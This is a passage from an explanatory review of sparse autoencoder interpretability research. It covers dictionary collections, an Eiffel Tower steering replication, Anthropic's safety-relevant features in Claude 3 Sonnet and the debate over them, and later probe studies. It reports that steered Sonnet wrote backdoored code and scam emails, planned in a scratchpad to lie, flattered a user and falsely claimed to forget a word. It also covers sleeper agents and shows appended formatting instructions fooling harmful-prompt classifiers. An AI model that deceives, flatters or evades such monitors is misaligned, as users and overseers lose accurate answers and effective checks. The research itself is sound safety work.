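| GPT-4 | One late layer | Up to 16 million | No |
| Gemma 2 | All in 2B and 9B, three in 27B | 16,000 to 1 million | Yes |
| Llama 3.1 8B | All | 32,000 and 128,000 | Yes |

The Gemma project shows how much compute and storage this work requires. Google DeepMind used over 20% of the compute it took to train GPT-3 and saved about 20 pebibytes of activations to disk. The activations for 8 billion tokens at a single position in the 9B model took up about 100 tebibytes. The whole collection contains over 30 million features, about as many as Anthropic's largest dictionary for one layer, though many are probably duplicates.

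Lieberum and colleagues also reproduced results on how understandable features are from *Jumping Ahead*, the study that introduced the JumpReLU design. In that study, human raters judged features from 131,000-feature dictionaries for three layers of Gemma 2 9B, a model anyone can download. They found the features of three newer autoencoder designs about equally interpretable, and automated explanations also showed little difference. This supports Anthropic's first claim, that the method yields understandable features in models well beyond toy size. However, the study compared autoencoder designs with one another, so it did not repeat Anthropic's comparison between features and neurons.

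Sonnet's dictionaries were trained on text without conversations, and the Gemma project also gives some idea of how much that matters. Lieberum and colleagues used dictionaries trained on the base version of Gemma 2 9B, which has had no chat training, to reconstruct the chat version's activations on 1,024 of its own answers. These reconstructions damaged the chat model's predictions only slightly more than reconstructions from dictionaries trained on the chat model itself.

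The base dictionaries scored lower on explained variance. Lieberum and colleagues suggested that finetuning mostly changes how strongly a model uses its existing features, while adding some chat features that matter little for predicting the next token. If this also holds for Sonnet, training its dictionaries without conversations did little harm overall, but they may have missed some features that matter in a chat assistant. The evidence is limited because even the chat model's dictionaries were trained on ordinary documents wrapped in chat formatting.

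The Gemma dictionaries damaged predictions most on Europarl, a collection of European Parliament proceedings in many languages, and least on mathematics problems. The team thought the Europarl result might be due to the mostly English training text. Sonnet's bridge feature responded to many languages, but this doesn't show that Sonnet's dictionaries reconstructed every language equally well.

He and colleagues also confirmed that a larger dictionary both splits old features and finds new ones, as in Sonnet. They reported that dead features were rarely a problem, even without the extra loss term that OpenAI had used to revive them. They began training with many features active at once and gradually lowered the number, because otherwise some features stayed inactive until halfway through. But their largest dictionaries had only 128,000 features. Dead features were also rare in Sonnet's 1M dictionary,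 at 2%, and were much more common in the 4M and 34M dictionaries, so the Llama results are little evidence about dictionaries that large.

Llama Scope is particularly useful for testing Templeton and colleagues' finding that a concept needs to be common enough in the text before it gets its own feature. Outsiders can't repeat this test for Sonnet because they don't have the text. Llama Scope used SlimPajama, a public collection, so anyone can count how often a concept appears in it and check whether either dictionary has a feature for it.

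### Larger collections since 2025

Developers have since extended these collections to newer and somewhat larger models. According to *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026), Google's Gemma Scope 2 covers Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) covers every layer of seven Qwen models, some of which use a mixture-of-experts design. Its dictionaries have 32,000 to 128,000 features, or 16 to 64 per dimension.

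None of these dictionaries is close in size to Sonnet's largest. Even if Sonnet's width is at its upper limit, that dictionary had over 1,000 features per dimension, or about 400 counting only the alive ones. The largest dictionary for Gemma 2 2B has about 455 features per dimension. The newer projects therefore test whether the method works on more models and layers, rather than what happens in dictionaries with tens of millions of features.

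In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) concluded from the earlier collections that understandable features appear consistently across different models. Their own dictionaries for Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters included features that could push a model towards refusing requests. They counted an answer as a refusal if it contained a phrase such as "I'm sorry". This test is crude because it doesn't check whether the rest of the answer makes sense.

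*ScopeSAE* (2026) gives some evidence that larger models yield more interpretable features. With the same training method, the number of features counted as interpretable rose from 433 in a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters to 14,022 in Llama 3.1 8B, about 32 times as many in a model 16 times as large. This fits Anthropic's view that larger models have more features for a dictionary to find. But the two models come from different families, and larger models were also allowed more active features per token, so model size may not explain the whole increase.

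### An Eiffel Tower version of the demo

Golden Gate Claude was online for only a day, and Anthropic published no scores for it. A researcher later tried to reproduce the demo by steering Llama 3.1 8B toward the Eiffel Tower, and knew of no earlier public attempt. The researcher wanted partly to understand why the demo had seemed so successful when AxBench found steering with sparse autoencoder features to be one of the weakest methods.

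The researcher used existing public dictionaries and searched for features on Neuronpedia, a website where people can look up features and try steering with them. In layer 15 of the model's 32, there was only one clear Eiffel Tower feature, and its highest recorded activation was 4.77. A few quick trials showed how hard it was to choose a strength:

| Strength | "Who are you?" | Request for business ideas |
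| --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | The model claimed to be a large metal structure | No obvious effect |
| 11 | Repetitive nonsense | A clear mention of the Eiffel Tower |

Anthropic had typically clamped features to 5 or 10 times their maximum, which would be about 24 or 48 here. In Llama, almost anything above 20 produced nonsense, and the researcher couldn't explain the difference. The two features may differ in size relative to the rest of the activation. The vectors in layer 15 have a typical length of about 15, so the Eiffel Tower feature at 10 times its maximum would be about three times as long as the whole vector. If the bridge feature's maximum was a much smaller part of Sonnet's activation vectors, the same multiple would have been less extreme. Sonnet is also a much larger model and may tolerate more steering.

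The researcher tried a range of steering strengths on 50 ordinary instructions to choose one. As in AxBench, a language model gave each answer separate grades from 0 to 2 for its use of the concept (here the Eiffel Tower), instruction-following and fluency, and the overall score was the harmonic mean of the three. The researcher also tracked repeated three-word sequences, uses of the word "Eiffel", and how unlikely each answer was under the unsteered model.

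At low strengths, nothing changed. As the strength rose, the model mentioned the tower more often, but its fluency and instruction-following fell abruptly. At still higher strengths, it stopped mentioning the tower and wrote strings such as "E E E E E". The best strength was about half the typical length of the activation vectors, or roughly twice the feature's natural maximum, and only a narrow range around it worked well.

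The researcher then compared this setting with an ordinary instruction to mention the Eiffel Tower in every response, using 400 new prompts. The instructed model had an average overall score of 1.67, against 0.44 for the steered one. The steered model's average grades were 1.03 for mentioning the tower, 1.35 for following the instruction and 0.78 for fluency. Its overall score is lower than all three because the harmonic mean of an answer's grades is zero if any of them is zero, and at least 1 otherwise. An average of 0.44 therefore means that at least 56% of the answers got a zero on at least one criterion.

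Clamping the feature, as Anthropic had done, produced more references to the tower than adding a fixed amount of its direction, without making the answers less fluent. AxBench had found the opposite for Gemma. The researcher suggested that clamping could overcome other features that might work against the steering, but did not test this. Making the model's word choices less random and penalising repeated words improved fluency. The AxBench team had decided against such a penalty because it often doesn't reflect how models are normally used.

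Anthropic suspected that it needed such high values because it steered with one feature at a time. In the last experiment, the researcher steered with two and then eight Eiffel Tower features in several layers, using an optimisation method to set their strengths. This improved the overall score only marginally, and references to the tower became slightly less common.

That is weak evidence against the explanation. The scores were noisy, so the search may have missed the best combination, and the chosen features may have largely duplicated each other. The researcher had also excluded features for Paris, towers and famous landmarks in general, although broader features of this kind were active alongside Sonnet's bridge feature.

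## The safety-relevant features and the dispute over them

Templeton and colleagues hoped that features would one day help people tell whether a model is safe, for example by revealing when it is lying, so they searched the dictionaries for features related to ways an AI system might cause harm. An appendix lists 90 of them with short descriptions, and the main text discusses several more. Critics soon asked whether any of these features had a practical use and whether Anthropic was overstating their importance.

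### How the team searched

The dictionaries had too many features to read through, so the team usually started with a concept and looked for features that matched it. The automatic labels made it easy to see what each candidate seemed to represent.

The team's main method to find features for a concept was to write a prompt about it and look at the features most active on a particular token. Often these responded to syntax, punctuation or single words instead of the concept. Sets of prompts worked better. The team kept a feature only if it was active on every prompt about the concept, and often also required it to be inactive on some prompts about other things. They sometimes had a Claude 3 model write the prompts, such as varied examples of AIs pretending to be good.

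Negative examples mattered most for images, because some features were strongly active on many pictures regardless of content. To find features for a photo of the Golden Gate Bridge, the team removed those also active on a photo of Taylor Swift. The bridge feature then ranked first, followed by two features for San Francisco and one for landmarks and nature trails.

The team found a feature for unsafe code by fitting a linear classifier to a small dataset of secure and vulnerable programs. The classifier used feature activations to tell the two apart.

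From a useful feature, the researchers could also find its nearest neighbours, the features with the most similar directions. They used attribution to rank features by their estimated effect on the next word. When a user asked how to make an illegal drug, Sonnet's reply began "I cannot", and a general harm feature contributed most to "cannot". That feature is also active on text about credit-card theft, slurs, violence and abuse, so its activity may indicate that the model is about to refuse.

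Of these methods, only attribution considers a feature's effect on the output. The others can find a feature that fits the concept by chance, so the team used steering to test some of the features they found. Korznikov and colleagues later used partly random dictionaries to demonstrate the risk of chance matches.

### What they found

The appendix sorts its 90 features into eleven categories, with 22 features from the 1M dictionary and 68 from the 34M one:

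| Category | Features | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bias and misinformation | 14 | Gender stereotypes |
| Weapons of mass destruction and catastrophic risks | 14 | The threat of biological weapons |
| Dangers of AI | 11 | An AI that pursues a goal with disregard for human values |
| Dangerous or criminal behaviour | 11 | Scam emails |
| Deception and social manipulation | 10 | Getting close to someone for an ulterior motive |
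| Power-seeking | 7 | Friends who betray each other |
| Toxicity, hate and abuse | 6 | Insults against minority groups |
| Representations of self | 6 | The limitations of ChatGPT and similar models |
| Situational awareness | 5 | Spying on someone without their knowledge |
| Software exploits | 3 | Backdoors in code |
| Politics | 3 | Criticism of left-wing politics |

Some of these names are easy to misread. In AI safety, situational awareness usually means a model's knowledge of its own circumstances, such as whether someone is testing it, but the five features in that category are about topics such as spying, hidden meanings and a sudden feeling of unease. A "treacherous turn" usually means that an AI system cooperates until it is strong enough to stop. The feature with that name in the main text is active on passages about companies that reveal their real intentions once a takeover is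 complete or their platform is dominant. The appendix describes it as "People exposing their true goals after a triggering event". Sonnet may also use this feature to represent treacherous AI systems, but the published examples don't show this.

Two of the code features also responded to images. The unsafe code feature was active on pictures of people bypassing security measures, and the backdoor feature was active on pictures of hidden cameras and of jewellery with a hidden USB drive.

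Raising a feature's activation usually produced the behaviour that its label suggests:

| Feature | Clamped to | Usual answer | Answer when steered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unsafe code | 5 times its maximum | A correct program that copies some text | A program that reserves one byte too few for the copy and never releases the memory |
| Gender bias awareness | 5 times its maximum | Sentences about a nurse that alternate between "she" and "he" | Only "she" and "her", with a remark that most nurses have historically been women |
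| Scam emails | 10 times its maximum | A refusal to write an email asking for money | An urgent email asking for $1,000,000 |

With the backdoor feature raised, Sonnet wrote what looked like a working backdoor and named one of its variables "socket_backdoor". With a secrecy feature at 5 times its maximum, Sonnet used a scratchpad, a space where it reasons before answering, to write out a plan to lie to the user.

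When the team clamped a feature for hatred and slurs to 20 times its maximum activation, Sonnet alternated between racist abuse and attacks on itself for producing it, at one point calling itself a "deplorable bot" that should be removed from the internet. The researchers found this unnerving, partly because it suggested some kind of internal conflict. They stressed that it doesn't mean Sonnet would say racist things in normal use, since they were forcing it to do something it had been strongly trained not to do.

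### Flattery, forgetting and the assistant

In the first of three cases the team described in more detail, a user claims to have invented the saying "Stop and smell the roses". Sonnet normally replies that the saying is old and well known, then politely explains what it means. When the team clamped a feature for sycophantic praise to 5 times its maximum, Sonnet called the saying brilliant, accepted that the user had come up with it, and declared the user "an unmatched genius".

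The steered answer is worse in two ways: it flatters the user, and it drops a correct fact. The second is the more serious problem in an assistant. But the published text that activates this feature most strongly consists largely of people grovelling before emperors and other powerful figures, and the experiment doesn't show whether the feature is active when Sonnet flatters users without being steered. Nor did the team test whether turning it down makes Sonnet more willing to correct people. (Anyone who wants to look the feature up will find two numbers for it in the report, 847723 and 844723, presumably because of a typing error.)

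The second case concerns dishonesty. The team asked Sonnet to "forget" a word, and it said that it had. A transformer can't do this, because the word is still in the text it processes to produce its next answer. Among the features active just before that answer, the researchers noticed one for internal conflicts and dilemmas. Nearby features in the dictionary include ones for trade-offs, opposing principles, reluctance and guilt. When the researchers clamped the conflict feature to twice its maximum activation, Sonnet revealed the word and explained that it could not forget information. Raising a separate feature for openness and honesty also produced a truthful answer.

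In *Easily Interpretable Summary of New Interpretability Paper*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2024) at first found this an odd example of deception, because the user seems to want the model to play along. After another commentator pointed out that the usual answer is plainly untrue, Mowshowitz agreed that it is dishonest, but only in the sense of going along with a social fiction.

Templeton and colleagues gave the conflict feature as an example of what dictionaries can add, because they might not have thought to look for it. Someone training a probe for deception would have to decide in advance what deception looks like. But Templeton and colleagues tried only one kind of prompt, so they don't know how often the feature is active when Sonnet is being truthful. If 1% of a model's answers were deceptive, a feature might be active before 90% of those answers and 5% of the honest ones. Among 10,000 answers,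 it would flag 90 deceptive ones and 495 honest ones, so only about 15% of the flagged answers would be deceptive. A feature for inner conflict might also be active before many honest answers to difficult questions.

The third case involved a feature for dialogue and assistants, which was active on a wide range of prompts in Sonnet's chat format. The dictionaries' training text had no conversations in that format, and the published examples of text that activates the feature include job interviews, a talk-show host and a secretary. The researchers speculated that the feature is important to how Sonnet represents its persona as an assistant. When they clamped it to −2 times its maximum and asked "Who are you?", Sonnet answered, "I am a person who is here to help you," instead of saying that it was an AI made by Anthropic.

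This fits the team's interpretation, although the offer of help suggests that part of the assistant role remained. The autoencoder never produces negative activations on its own, as with the code-error feature, so the result doesn't show that Sonnet would describe itself as a person whenever this feature is inactive.

The team also asked Sonnet questions about itself, such as "How do you feel?", and excluded any features that were also active on a question about the weather. The remaining features included ones for robots, ghosts and souls, being trapped, service work, insincere answers of "I'm fine", fictional characters who realise that they are fictional, and an AI that becomes self-aware and threatens humanity.

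Templeton and colleagues concluded that Sonnet's representation of its assistant persona draws on common ideas about AI and is heavily humanised. They warned that the features involved don't show that the model is conscious or has malicious goals. For example, Sonnet may use features for emotions when saying that it has none, or a feature for dangerous AI when explaining that it was trained to be harmless.

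### What the team claimed about safety

The team claimed that the features exist, are active on the topics in question, and affect Sonnet's output in ways that fit their labels. The team did not claim to have made Sonnet safer, and wrote that it had not shown any feature to be "actually useful for safety", only that many seemed plausibly useful.

The team also said that finding these features should not change anyone's view of how dangerous models are. Researchers already knew that models can behave badly if they lack safety training or if users trick them into ignoring it (jailbreaking). Training text also includes many stories about betrayal, flatterers and killer robots, so it would be surprising if a model trained on a wide range of text had no features for them. The team was interested in being able to find such features in large numbers and change them.

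Anthropic's researchers thought it more important to learn when the features are active, such as which ones are active during a jailbreak, when someone asks Claude about its goals, or when a model has been trained to misbehave in response to a hidden trigger. They also asked whether they could use features to detect that finetuning had made bad behaviour more likely.

They also worried that the answers might depend on how a dictionary happens to divide up concepts. If another dictionary grouped ideas about AI or dishonesty differently, a striking result might disappear. Later studies made this worry more serious by finding differences between dictionaries trained from different seeds.

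The team hoped that interpretability could become a kind of "test set for safety" that shows whether a model that behaves well in training will also behave well in use. The analysis would then have to work on inputs unlike those used to build the dictionary. They saw two reasons for optimism:

- The autoencoders were trained only on text, yet the features also responded to images.
- Features often responded both to abstract discussion of something and to actual instances of it. If the training text discusses a danger in general terms, the resulting feature might also detect a specific case.

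Both observations are encouraging but limited. Sonnet had learned to process images before the team trained a dictionary on it, so the model may already have represented a picture of the bridge in much the same way as a description of one. That would explain why the features carried over, but it wouldn't establish whether they also work for a type of behaviour that the model represents differently. Mowshowitz welcomed the result with images but didn't find it obvious that the second observation was a reason for optimism. For that observation to help with safety, a feature must also be active on nearly all instances of a danger, and the team had not measured this.

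Mowshowitz also warned that if developers start using features to guide training, they may push the model towards representing bad behaviour in ways the features miss. Nothing in Sonnet's training had so far rewarded it for looking safe to someone inspecting its features. Dangerous behaviour could also depend on a layer that the dictionary doesn't cover.

### Casper's ten predictions

The best-known criticism came on the day the report was released. Stephen Casper, a researcher at MIT, had published ten predictions on 5 May about what Anthropic's next paper on sparse autoencoders would contain. In *EIS XIII* (Casper, 2024), he judged that the paper had done the first three and none of the others:

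| | What the paper might do | Casper's probability | Done? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Have people check whether the text that activates a feature looks coherent | 99% | Yes |
| 2 | Turn hand-picked features up or down | 95% | Yes |
| 3 | Show with hand-picked examples that some useful type of task is possible | 80% | Yes |
| 4 | Finetune a model through its features and beat methods such as LoRA | 20% | No |
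| 5 | Show that running a model through its autoencoder removes harmful abilities that the autoencoder's training data didn't cover | 20% | No |
| 6 | Find and fix a harmful behaviour that the training data did cover, and do it competitively | 25% | No |
| 7 | Find and fix a fault that the training data didn't cover | 5% | No |
| 8 | Use reconstruction error to detect unusual events such as jailbreaks | 15% | No |
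| 9 | Train a model to withstand harmful changes to its feature activations | 10% | No |
| 10 | Make arbitrary edits to a model, without choosing them to suit the known features | 5% | No |

The paper did the three things he had considered more likely than not, and none of the other seven. He nevertheless said that it had fallen short of his expectations. To measure this, he gave it $1-p$ points for each thing it did and subtracted $p$ points for each thing it didn't do, where $p$ is the probability he had assigned. The paper gained $0.01 + 0.05 + 0.20 = 0.26$ points for the first three and lost 1.00 for the other seven, for a total of −0.74.

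This score is the number of items the paper completed minus the number Casper expected. His probabilities add up to 3.74, and the paper completed 3, which is a small shortfall. If the items were independent, his probabilities implied a 33% chance that none of the last seven would happen, and the exact result was the most likely one. He had also said that items 4 and 5 wouldn't really count as interpretability. So the score is weak evidence that the paper did unusually badly.

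Casper's argument about what was missing is much stronger. The first three items had all appeared in earlier research, and none of them could show that sparse autoencoders do anything better than other tools. He wrote that the paper relied on cherry-picked examples and "streetlight" demonstrations, in which researchers pick tasks they already know their method can do. In the comments, he described a fairer test in which researchers would choose a set of edits in advance, make them with the autoencoder, and compare the results with those of other editing, finetuning and steering methods. He admitted that this would be difficult, because researchers would first need a lot of compute to train a dictionary.

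Scaling Monosemanticity compared its features with steering vectors only informally, and only in cases where the features worked, so Casper was right that the paper had no competitive baseline, as he used the term.

He also objected to how Anthropic presented its work. He thought claims such as "Sparse autoencoders produce interpretable features for large models" were too general for the evidence. He criticised the paper for omitting earlier research on interpretability illusions, in which part of a network looks more understandable than it is, and said Anthropic's papers did not go through peer review, which might catch such problems. In his view, the company and its employees promoted every new paper as groundbreaking. He was beginning to suspect that "safety washing" explained the team's approach better than practical safety work did. He used the term for research that serves to win credit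 for safety on social media, in the news and in government.

Casper still praised the paper's "brilliant experiments", thought sparse autoencoders could prove useful, and pointed to a recent study by other researchers that had used them on a practical task without cherry-picking.

### Replies to Casper

Several readers thought Casper's criticism was too harsh. One argued that it was important to find out whether the method scales, because nobody knew in advance. It might have worked worse on a large model because of technical compromises, or better because a large model has more room and needs less superposition. The reader added that independent researchers could run some of the experiments Casper wanted, but not the scaling experiment. This reader was content for Anthropic to leave the other tests for later, but would be more inclined to agree with Casper if the company hadn't made significant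 progress on them within a year.

Mowshowitz thought that Casper was asking whether the technique beats the alternatives, while Anthropic was asking whether it works and what it can do. He considered Casper's criticism a useful corrective for people who had become overexcited, but thought it held a single paper to an unreasonable standard, since a team has to publish at some point.

Another defence was that control is only one use for a dictionary. John Pressman, whom Mowshowitz quotes, argued that a steering vector imposes the researcher's own concept on the model, whereas a dictionary is trained without one and so can show which concepts the model has learned. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, thought the two sides were partly arguing about different things. In his view, Scaling Monosemanticity was meant to show that the method scales and finds abstract features,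 but much of the excitement came from people who had never heard of steering, and critics who called the work "steering with extra steps" were responding to them. He thought Sonnet was the largest model he had seen anyone steer, but that this differed from earlier work only in degree.

Mowshowitz also reported that one of the authors had denied cherry-picking the examples, and Anthropic had published 3,000 randomly chosen features, 1,000 from each dictionary. These let readers judge how understandable a typical feature is. But they don't show whether steering works as well for a typical feature as for those in the report, so they answer only part of Casper's objection.

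Some readers agreed with Casper. One wanted to know whether changing the sycophancy features would affect scores on standard sycophancy tests. This reader had also looked at examples for a feature about AI as an existential threat and found clearly relevant text in the lowest range of activation, including a line about machines programmed to destroy all technology but their own. That makes the feature hard to use as an alarm, because a high threshold would miss such cases and one near zero would presumably flag a lot of irrelevant text.

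Some members of Anthropic's team had described a larger plan to list a model's features and check that none of them indicates deception. Another reader doubted this plan, which would need far more precise results than the team had. The reader also thought it unhealthy to overrate a field whose purpose is to detect subtle and dangerous failures.

The dispute over motives is harder to settle. Mowshowitz was confident that the team cared about real safety progress, but felt that the paper often presented its results as favorably as possible. Casper's evidence concerns publicity, which can be exaggerated even when the researchers are sincere. Despite the disagreement, Casper later co-wrote *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) with Joshua Batson and Jack Lindsey, who had both co-written the Sonnet report.

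Mowshowitz had expected most of the missing items to happen within a year. The prediction market site Manifold hosted a question on whether anyone would publicly achieve eight or more of the ten by 26 May 2025, using a model roughly as good as Sonnet. The question resolved to "no". Three items were already done, so a "yes" required five of the other seven. Four of the seven, still a majority, could have happened without changing the result.

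### The press and the "black box" claim

The *New York Times* covered the work on the day the report appeared. Casper believed Anthropic had arranged the timing, but he said the article included helpful comments on the limitations. Anthropic's Chris Olah said in the article that many challenges remained but that the one that had seemed scariest no longer looked like a roadblock. A reader cited this remark as evidence that Anthropic had been open about the limits. The remark is also optimistic, and a casual reader could easily remember only the second half.

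Other coverage ranged from cautious to enthusiastic. The Star's *AI's black boxes just got a little less mysterious* (2024), a reprint of the *Times* article, said in a photo caption that the researchers claimed to have found "clues" that might help prevent misuse. GZERO Media's *Looking inside the black box* reported hope that AI companies would soon have much more control over their models. The episode description for Hard Fork, a *New York Times* podcast on which Batson appeared, called the Golden Gate experiment "a major breakthrough" in understanding language models. Mowshowitz found the *Times* article reasonably accurate but worried that it overstated the progress.

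Casper was more concerned about the effect on governments. In October 2023, the day after Anthropic published its study of a one-layer model, a widely shared social media post declared that the hard problem of mechanistic interpretability had been solved and that safe superintelligence was certain to follow. A more consequential dispute then centred on the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), which argued for the benefits of open-source AI in its *written evidence on Large Language Models* for a House of Lords committee. According to Mowshowitz, who quotes the passage, the firm also said that advocates of AI safety rules often describe models as black boxes, but that "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved this issue".

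A commenter on Casper's post traced the same claim to a letter to President Biden, whose signatories included the firm's founders, the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the programmer John Carmack. Carmack later said he had not proofread the letter. He and Martin Casado, a partner at the firm, acknowledged that the claim was false.

Casper held Anthropic partly responsible because its publicity seemed to him to have led to the investors' claim. One reader called this unfair and said the error was the investors' own, since Anthropic's researchers had said clearly that interpretability was far from solved. In the Sonnet report, they had even questioned whether their training objective captured what they cared about. Nanda and Mowshowitz agreed and accused the investment firm of lying to governments, though Mowshowitz thought Anthropic's overall presentation made such misunderstandings easier.

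Casper accepted that these points were "basically fair" but still thought Anthropic's broad headline claims contributed to the misconception. Another reader suggested that it could be reasonable to ask researchers to write with hostile readers in mind, though the effort might not be worth it. Anthropic expected policymakers to take an interest in the Sonnet report, since it thanked its policy team in the acknowledgments for help with a two-page policy summary.

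The Sonnet report can't have caused the investors' claim, because Casper was already complaining about it on the day the report came out. It is also uncertain whether Anthropic's earlier study influenced the claim. According to techUK's *House of Lords inquiry report on LLMs released*, the committee's call for evidence ran from July to September 2023, and the study appeared on 4 October. If the firm met the deadline, it made the claim before the study was published. If it submitted later, the study may have influenced the claim, but a dictionary for a one-layer model with 512 neurons could not have justified saying that the black-box problem was solved.

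## Whether such features have since proved useful for safety work

The 2024 report left questions for later research, such as which features are active during a jailbreak or in a sleeper agent (a model with a hidden trigger for bad behaviour), and whether features could reveal harmful finetuning. Templeton and colleagues also asked which features Claude would have to activate or suppress before it gave advice on biological or chemical weapons. Researchers have since partly answered some of these questions, mostly in newer models.

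Perhaps the clearest evidence that such features are useful for safety work comes from studies of finetuning. In June 2025, OpenAI researchers studied versions of GPT-4o that had been finetuned on narrow sets of bad answers, such as insecure code, and then behaved badly on unrelated topics too. They used a sparse autoencoder to compare activations before and after finetuning, and found a "toxic persona" feature that had become more active. Raising its activation made the original model misbehave, and lowering it made the finetuned model behave better. Anthropic had tried a related method on sleeper agents in December 2024. It trained a sparse autoencoder on a model, continued training the autoencoder on the sleeper-agent version, and looked for the features that had changed most.

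Features have also partly explained how a model responds to dangerous requests. In November 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku 129 questions with two options each, and it answered all of them correctly. When they added a sentence suggesting that the user would do something harmful with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%, about what guessing would give. The researchers found that features that detect harm interact with refusal features, and together they stop the model from attending to the correct option. Turning down a single refusal feature raised accuracy to 93%.

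This is a good explanation of one way a model withholds information. Templeton and colleagues had hoped for high assurance that a model won't help with weapons if certain features stay active or inactive, but an experiment with two-option questions can't provide that.

### Detecting dangerous prompts

A company could block dangerous requests by detecting them in the model's activations. In October 2024, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues tested whether features are good for this in *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*. They trained classifiers to separate harmful from harmless prompts related to bioweapons, using feature activations for some and ordinary linear probes on the model's own activations for others. They tested an 18-layer research model and Claude 3 Sonnet, and for Sonnet they trained a new dictionary of 1 million features with extra biology text.

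Each prompt has many tokens but needs only one label, so the team used either the feature activations on the last token or each feature's highest activation anywhere in the prompt. With the highest activations, the features did best on prompts written by a language model, but the linear probe did slightly better on a dataset called "human". The team wasn't sure why, but using the highest activations leaves about 100 times as many active features per prompt, which gives a classifier more chances to learn quirks of the synthetic text.

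The best result for features came from prompts in other languages and encodings, such as Korean, Hebrew and base64, where the feature classifier had an AUROC of 0.96 and the linear probe 0.90. AUROC is the chance that a classifier rates a random harmful prompt higher than a random harmless one, so the feature classifier put 4% of such pairs in the wrong order and the linear probe 10%. The linear probe also classified a harmless question about pneumonia differently when the question was written in texting shorthand, while the feature classifier didn't.

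Features also helped the team find a flaw in the training data. One feature that pushed the classifier towards "harmless" was active on instructions about academic formatting, such as a word count or italic headers, which were more common in the harmless prompts. The team made 900 new prompts by adding each of three such instructions to the end of 300 harmful prompts. Both kinds of classifier rated almost all of them harmless. The researchers also looked for a weakness by inspecting the linear probe, but the phrases they came up with, like "Thanks so much for your help!", fooled the classifiers far less often.

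Bricken and colleagues nevertheless called raw activations a strong baseline and warned that features add a lot of complexity. They also trained a classifier on the reconstruction error alone, and it did about as well as the one trained on features, so the part of the activations that the dictionary did not reconstruct contained much of the information the classifier needed. They suspected that shrinkage leaves some of each feature in the error.

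### Comparisons on many datasets

A method can do well on a single topic, such as bioweapons, by luck. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), by Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues, tested probes on a wide variety of datasets, including some with few examples or many wrong labels. A sparse probe, which uses only a handful of features, should have its best chance of an advantage on those harder datasets, because it is less able to fit noise.

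*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* found that sparse probes rarely beat ordinary methods. They had an advantage when many labels were wrong and perhaps when examples were scarce, and they did better on simple concepts that had one closely matching feature. But almost any method will win on some datasets if researchers try enough of them. To allow for this, the paper also compared combinations of methods, and those that included sparse autoencoders did not consistently beat combinations of ordinary methods.

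Other apparent advantages also disappeared. The team found a feature that judged whether sentences were grammatical about as accurately as the official labels of a standard dataset, which showed how unreliable those labels were. But simpler methods exposed bad data about as well. *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* describes a pattern in which promising results for sparse autoencoders "initially tricked" the team, and the improvement vanished once they found a strong baseline. They had wanted the autoencoders to outperform the baselines, which makes the negative result more convincing. Casper had complained in *EIS XIII* that Anthropic's research lacked comparisons of this kind.

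### Google DeepMind's test

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a test of detecting when a user wants to do harm, whether or not the model refuses. They expected an ordinary linear probe to outperform features on prompts similar to its training data, since it learns from labelled examples, but hoped that features would do better on unfamiliar prompts.

The probes took as input the layer 20 activations of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. The 4,046 training prompts included harmful ones from HarmBench, a collection of dangerous requests, and harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions. The team added jailbreak text to some harmful prompts. It also made some prompts harmless without removing the dangerous words, for example by asking only how many words a passage contains. A separate set of 3,850 prompts came from other sources,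 with jailbreaks and harmless uses of dangerous words that were not in the training data.

The linear probe scored 1.0 on the training data and above 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. The best single feature couldn't fit the training data. A probe with about 20 features could, and it worked on new prompts from the same sources, but it did noticeably worse on the unfamiliar ones, the reverse of what the team had predicted.

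The original dictionaries had not been trained on real conversations with the model. Further training on such conversations closed only about half the gap between single features and the linear probe. This matters for the Sonnet dictionaries, whose training text had no conversations in Claude's chat format. Lieberum and colleagues had found that chat data made little difference to how well a dictionary preserves a model's predictions, but it evidently matters more for whether the dictionary has a good feature for harmful intent.

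Because the linear probe scored 0.999, the test could hardly have shown that features were better. Smith and colleagues would have found a close result encouraging if the features worked differently from the probe. They also cite an Apollo Research study in which linear probes detected deceptive behaviour better than features did.

### Why a linear probe can win

A linear probe with direction $\mathbf{w}$ rates each activation vector by the dot product $\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x}$. The activation vector is the dictionary's reconstruction plus the error $\mathbf{e}$, so the probe's rating is

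$$\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x} = \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{d}_i) + \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{b}^{\mathrm{dec}} + \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{e}.$$

A probe with 20 features keeps only 20 terms of the sum. That's enough if one feature matches the concept. But suppose "harmful intent" is an equally weighted mixture of 100 perpendicular features for things like violence, secrecy and illegal goods. The best direction built from 20 of them has a cosine similarity of only $\sqrt{20/100} \approx 0.45$ with the correct direction. A dictionary is trained without labels, so nothing in its training rewards having a single feature for harmful intent.

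Even a probe that uses every feature loses the last term, $\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{e}$. Smith and colleagues measured this loss by training linear probes on the reconstructions. With the original dictionary, the score fell by only 0.0018 on familiar prompts. It fell by 0.048, over 25 times as much, on unfamiliar prompts, where a safety monitor most needs to work.

Smith and colleagues had expected features to help because a probe can learn either true signs of harmful intent or accidents of the dataset, such as its formatting, and both work on familiar data. They thought that a probe using a few meaningful features would pick up the true signs. But the dictionary may have features for the accidents and lack them for the true signs. It may also have learned the relevant concepts badly or missed some of them. Or harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case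 the probe would do worse even with a perfect dictionary. They guessed that several of these explanations were partly right.

### Searching for problems nobody has described

Researchers have to choose what a linear probe should detect, but they can train a sparse autoencoder without making that choice. The fairest test of a sparse autoencoder's value is therefore probably a search for something unexpected.

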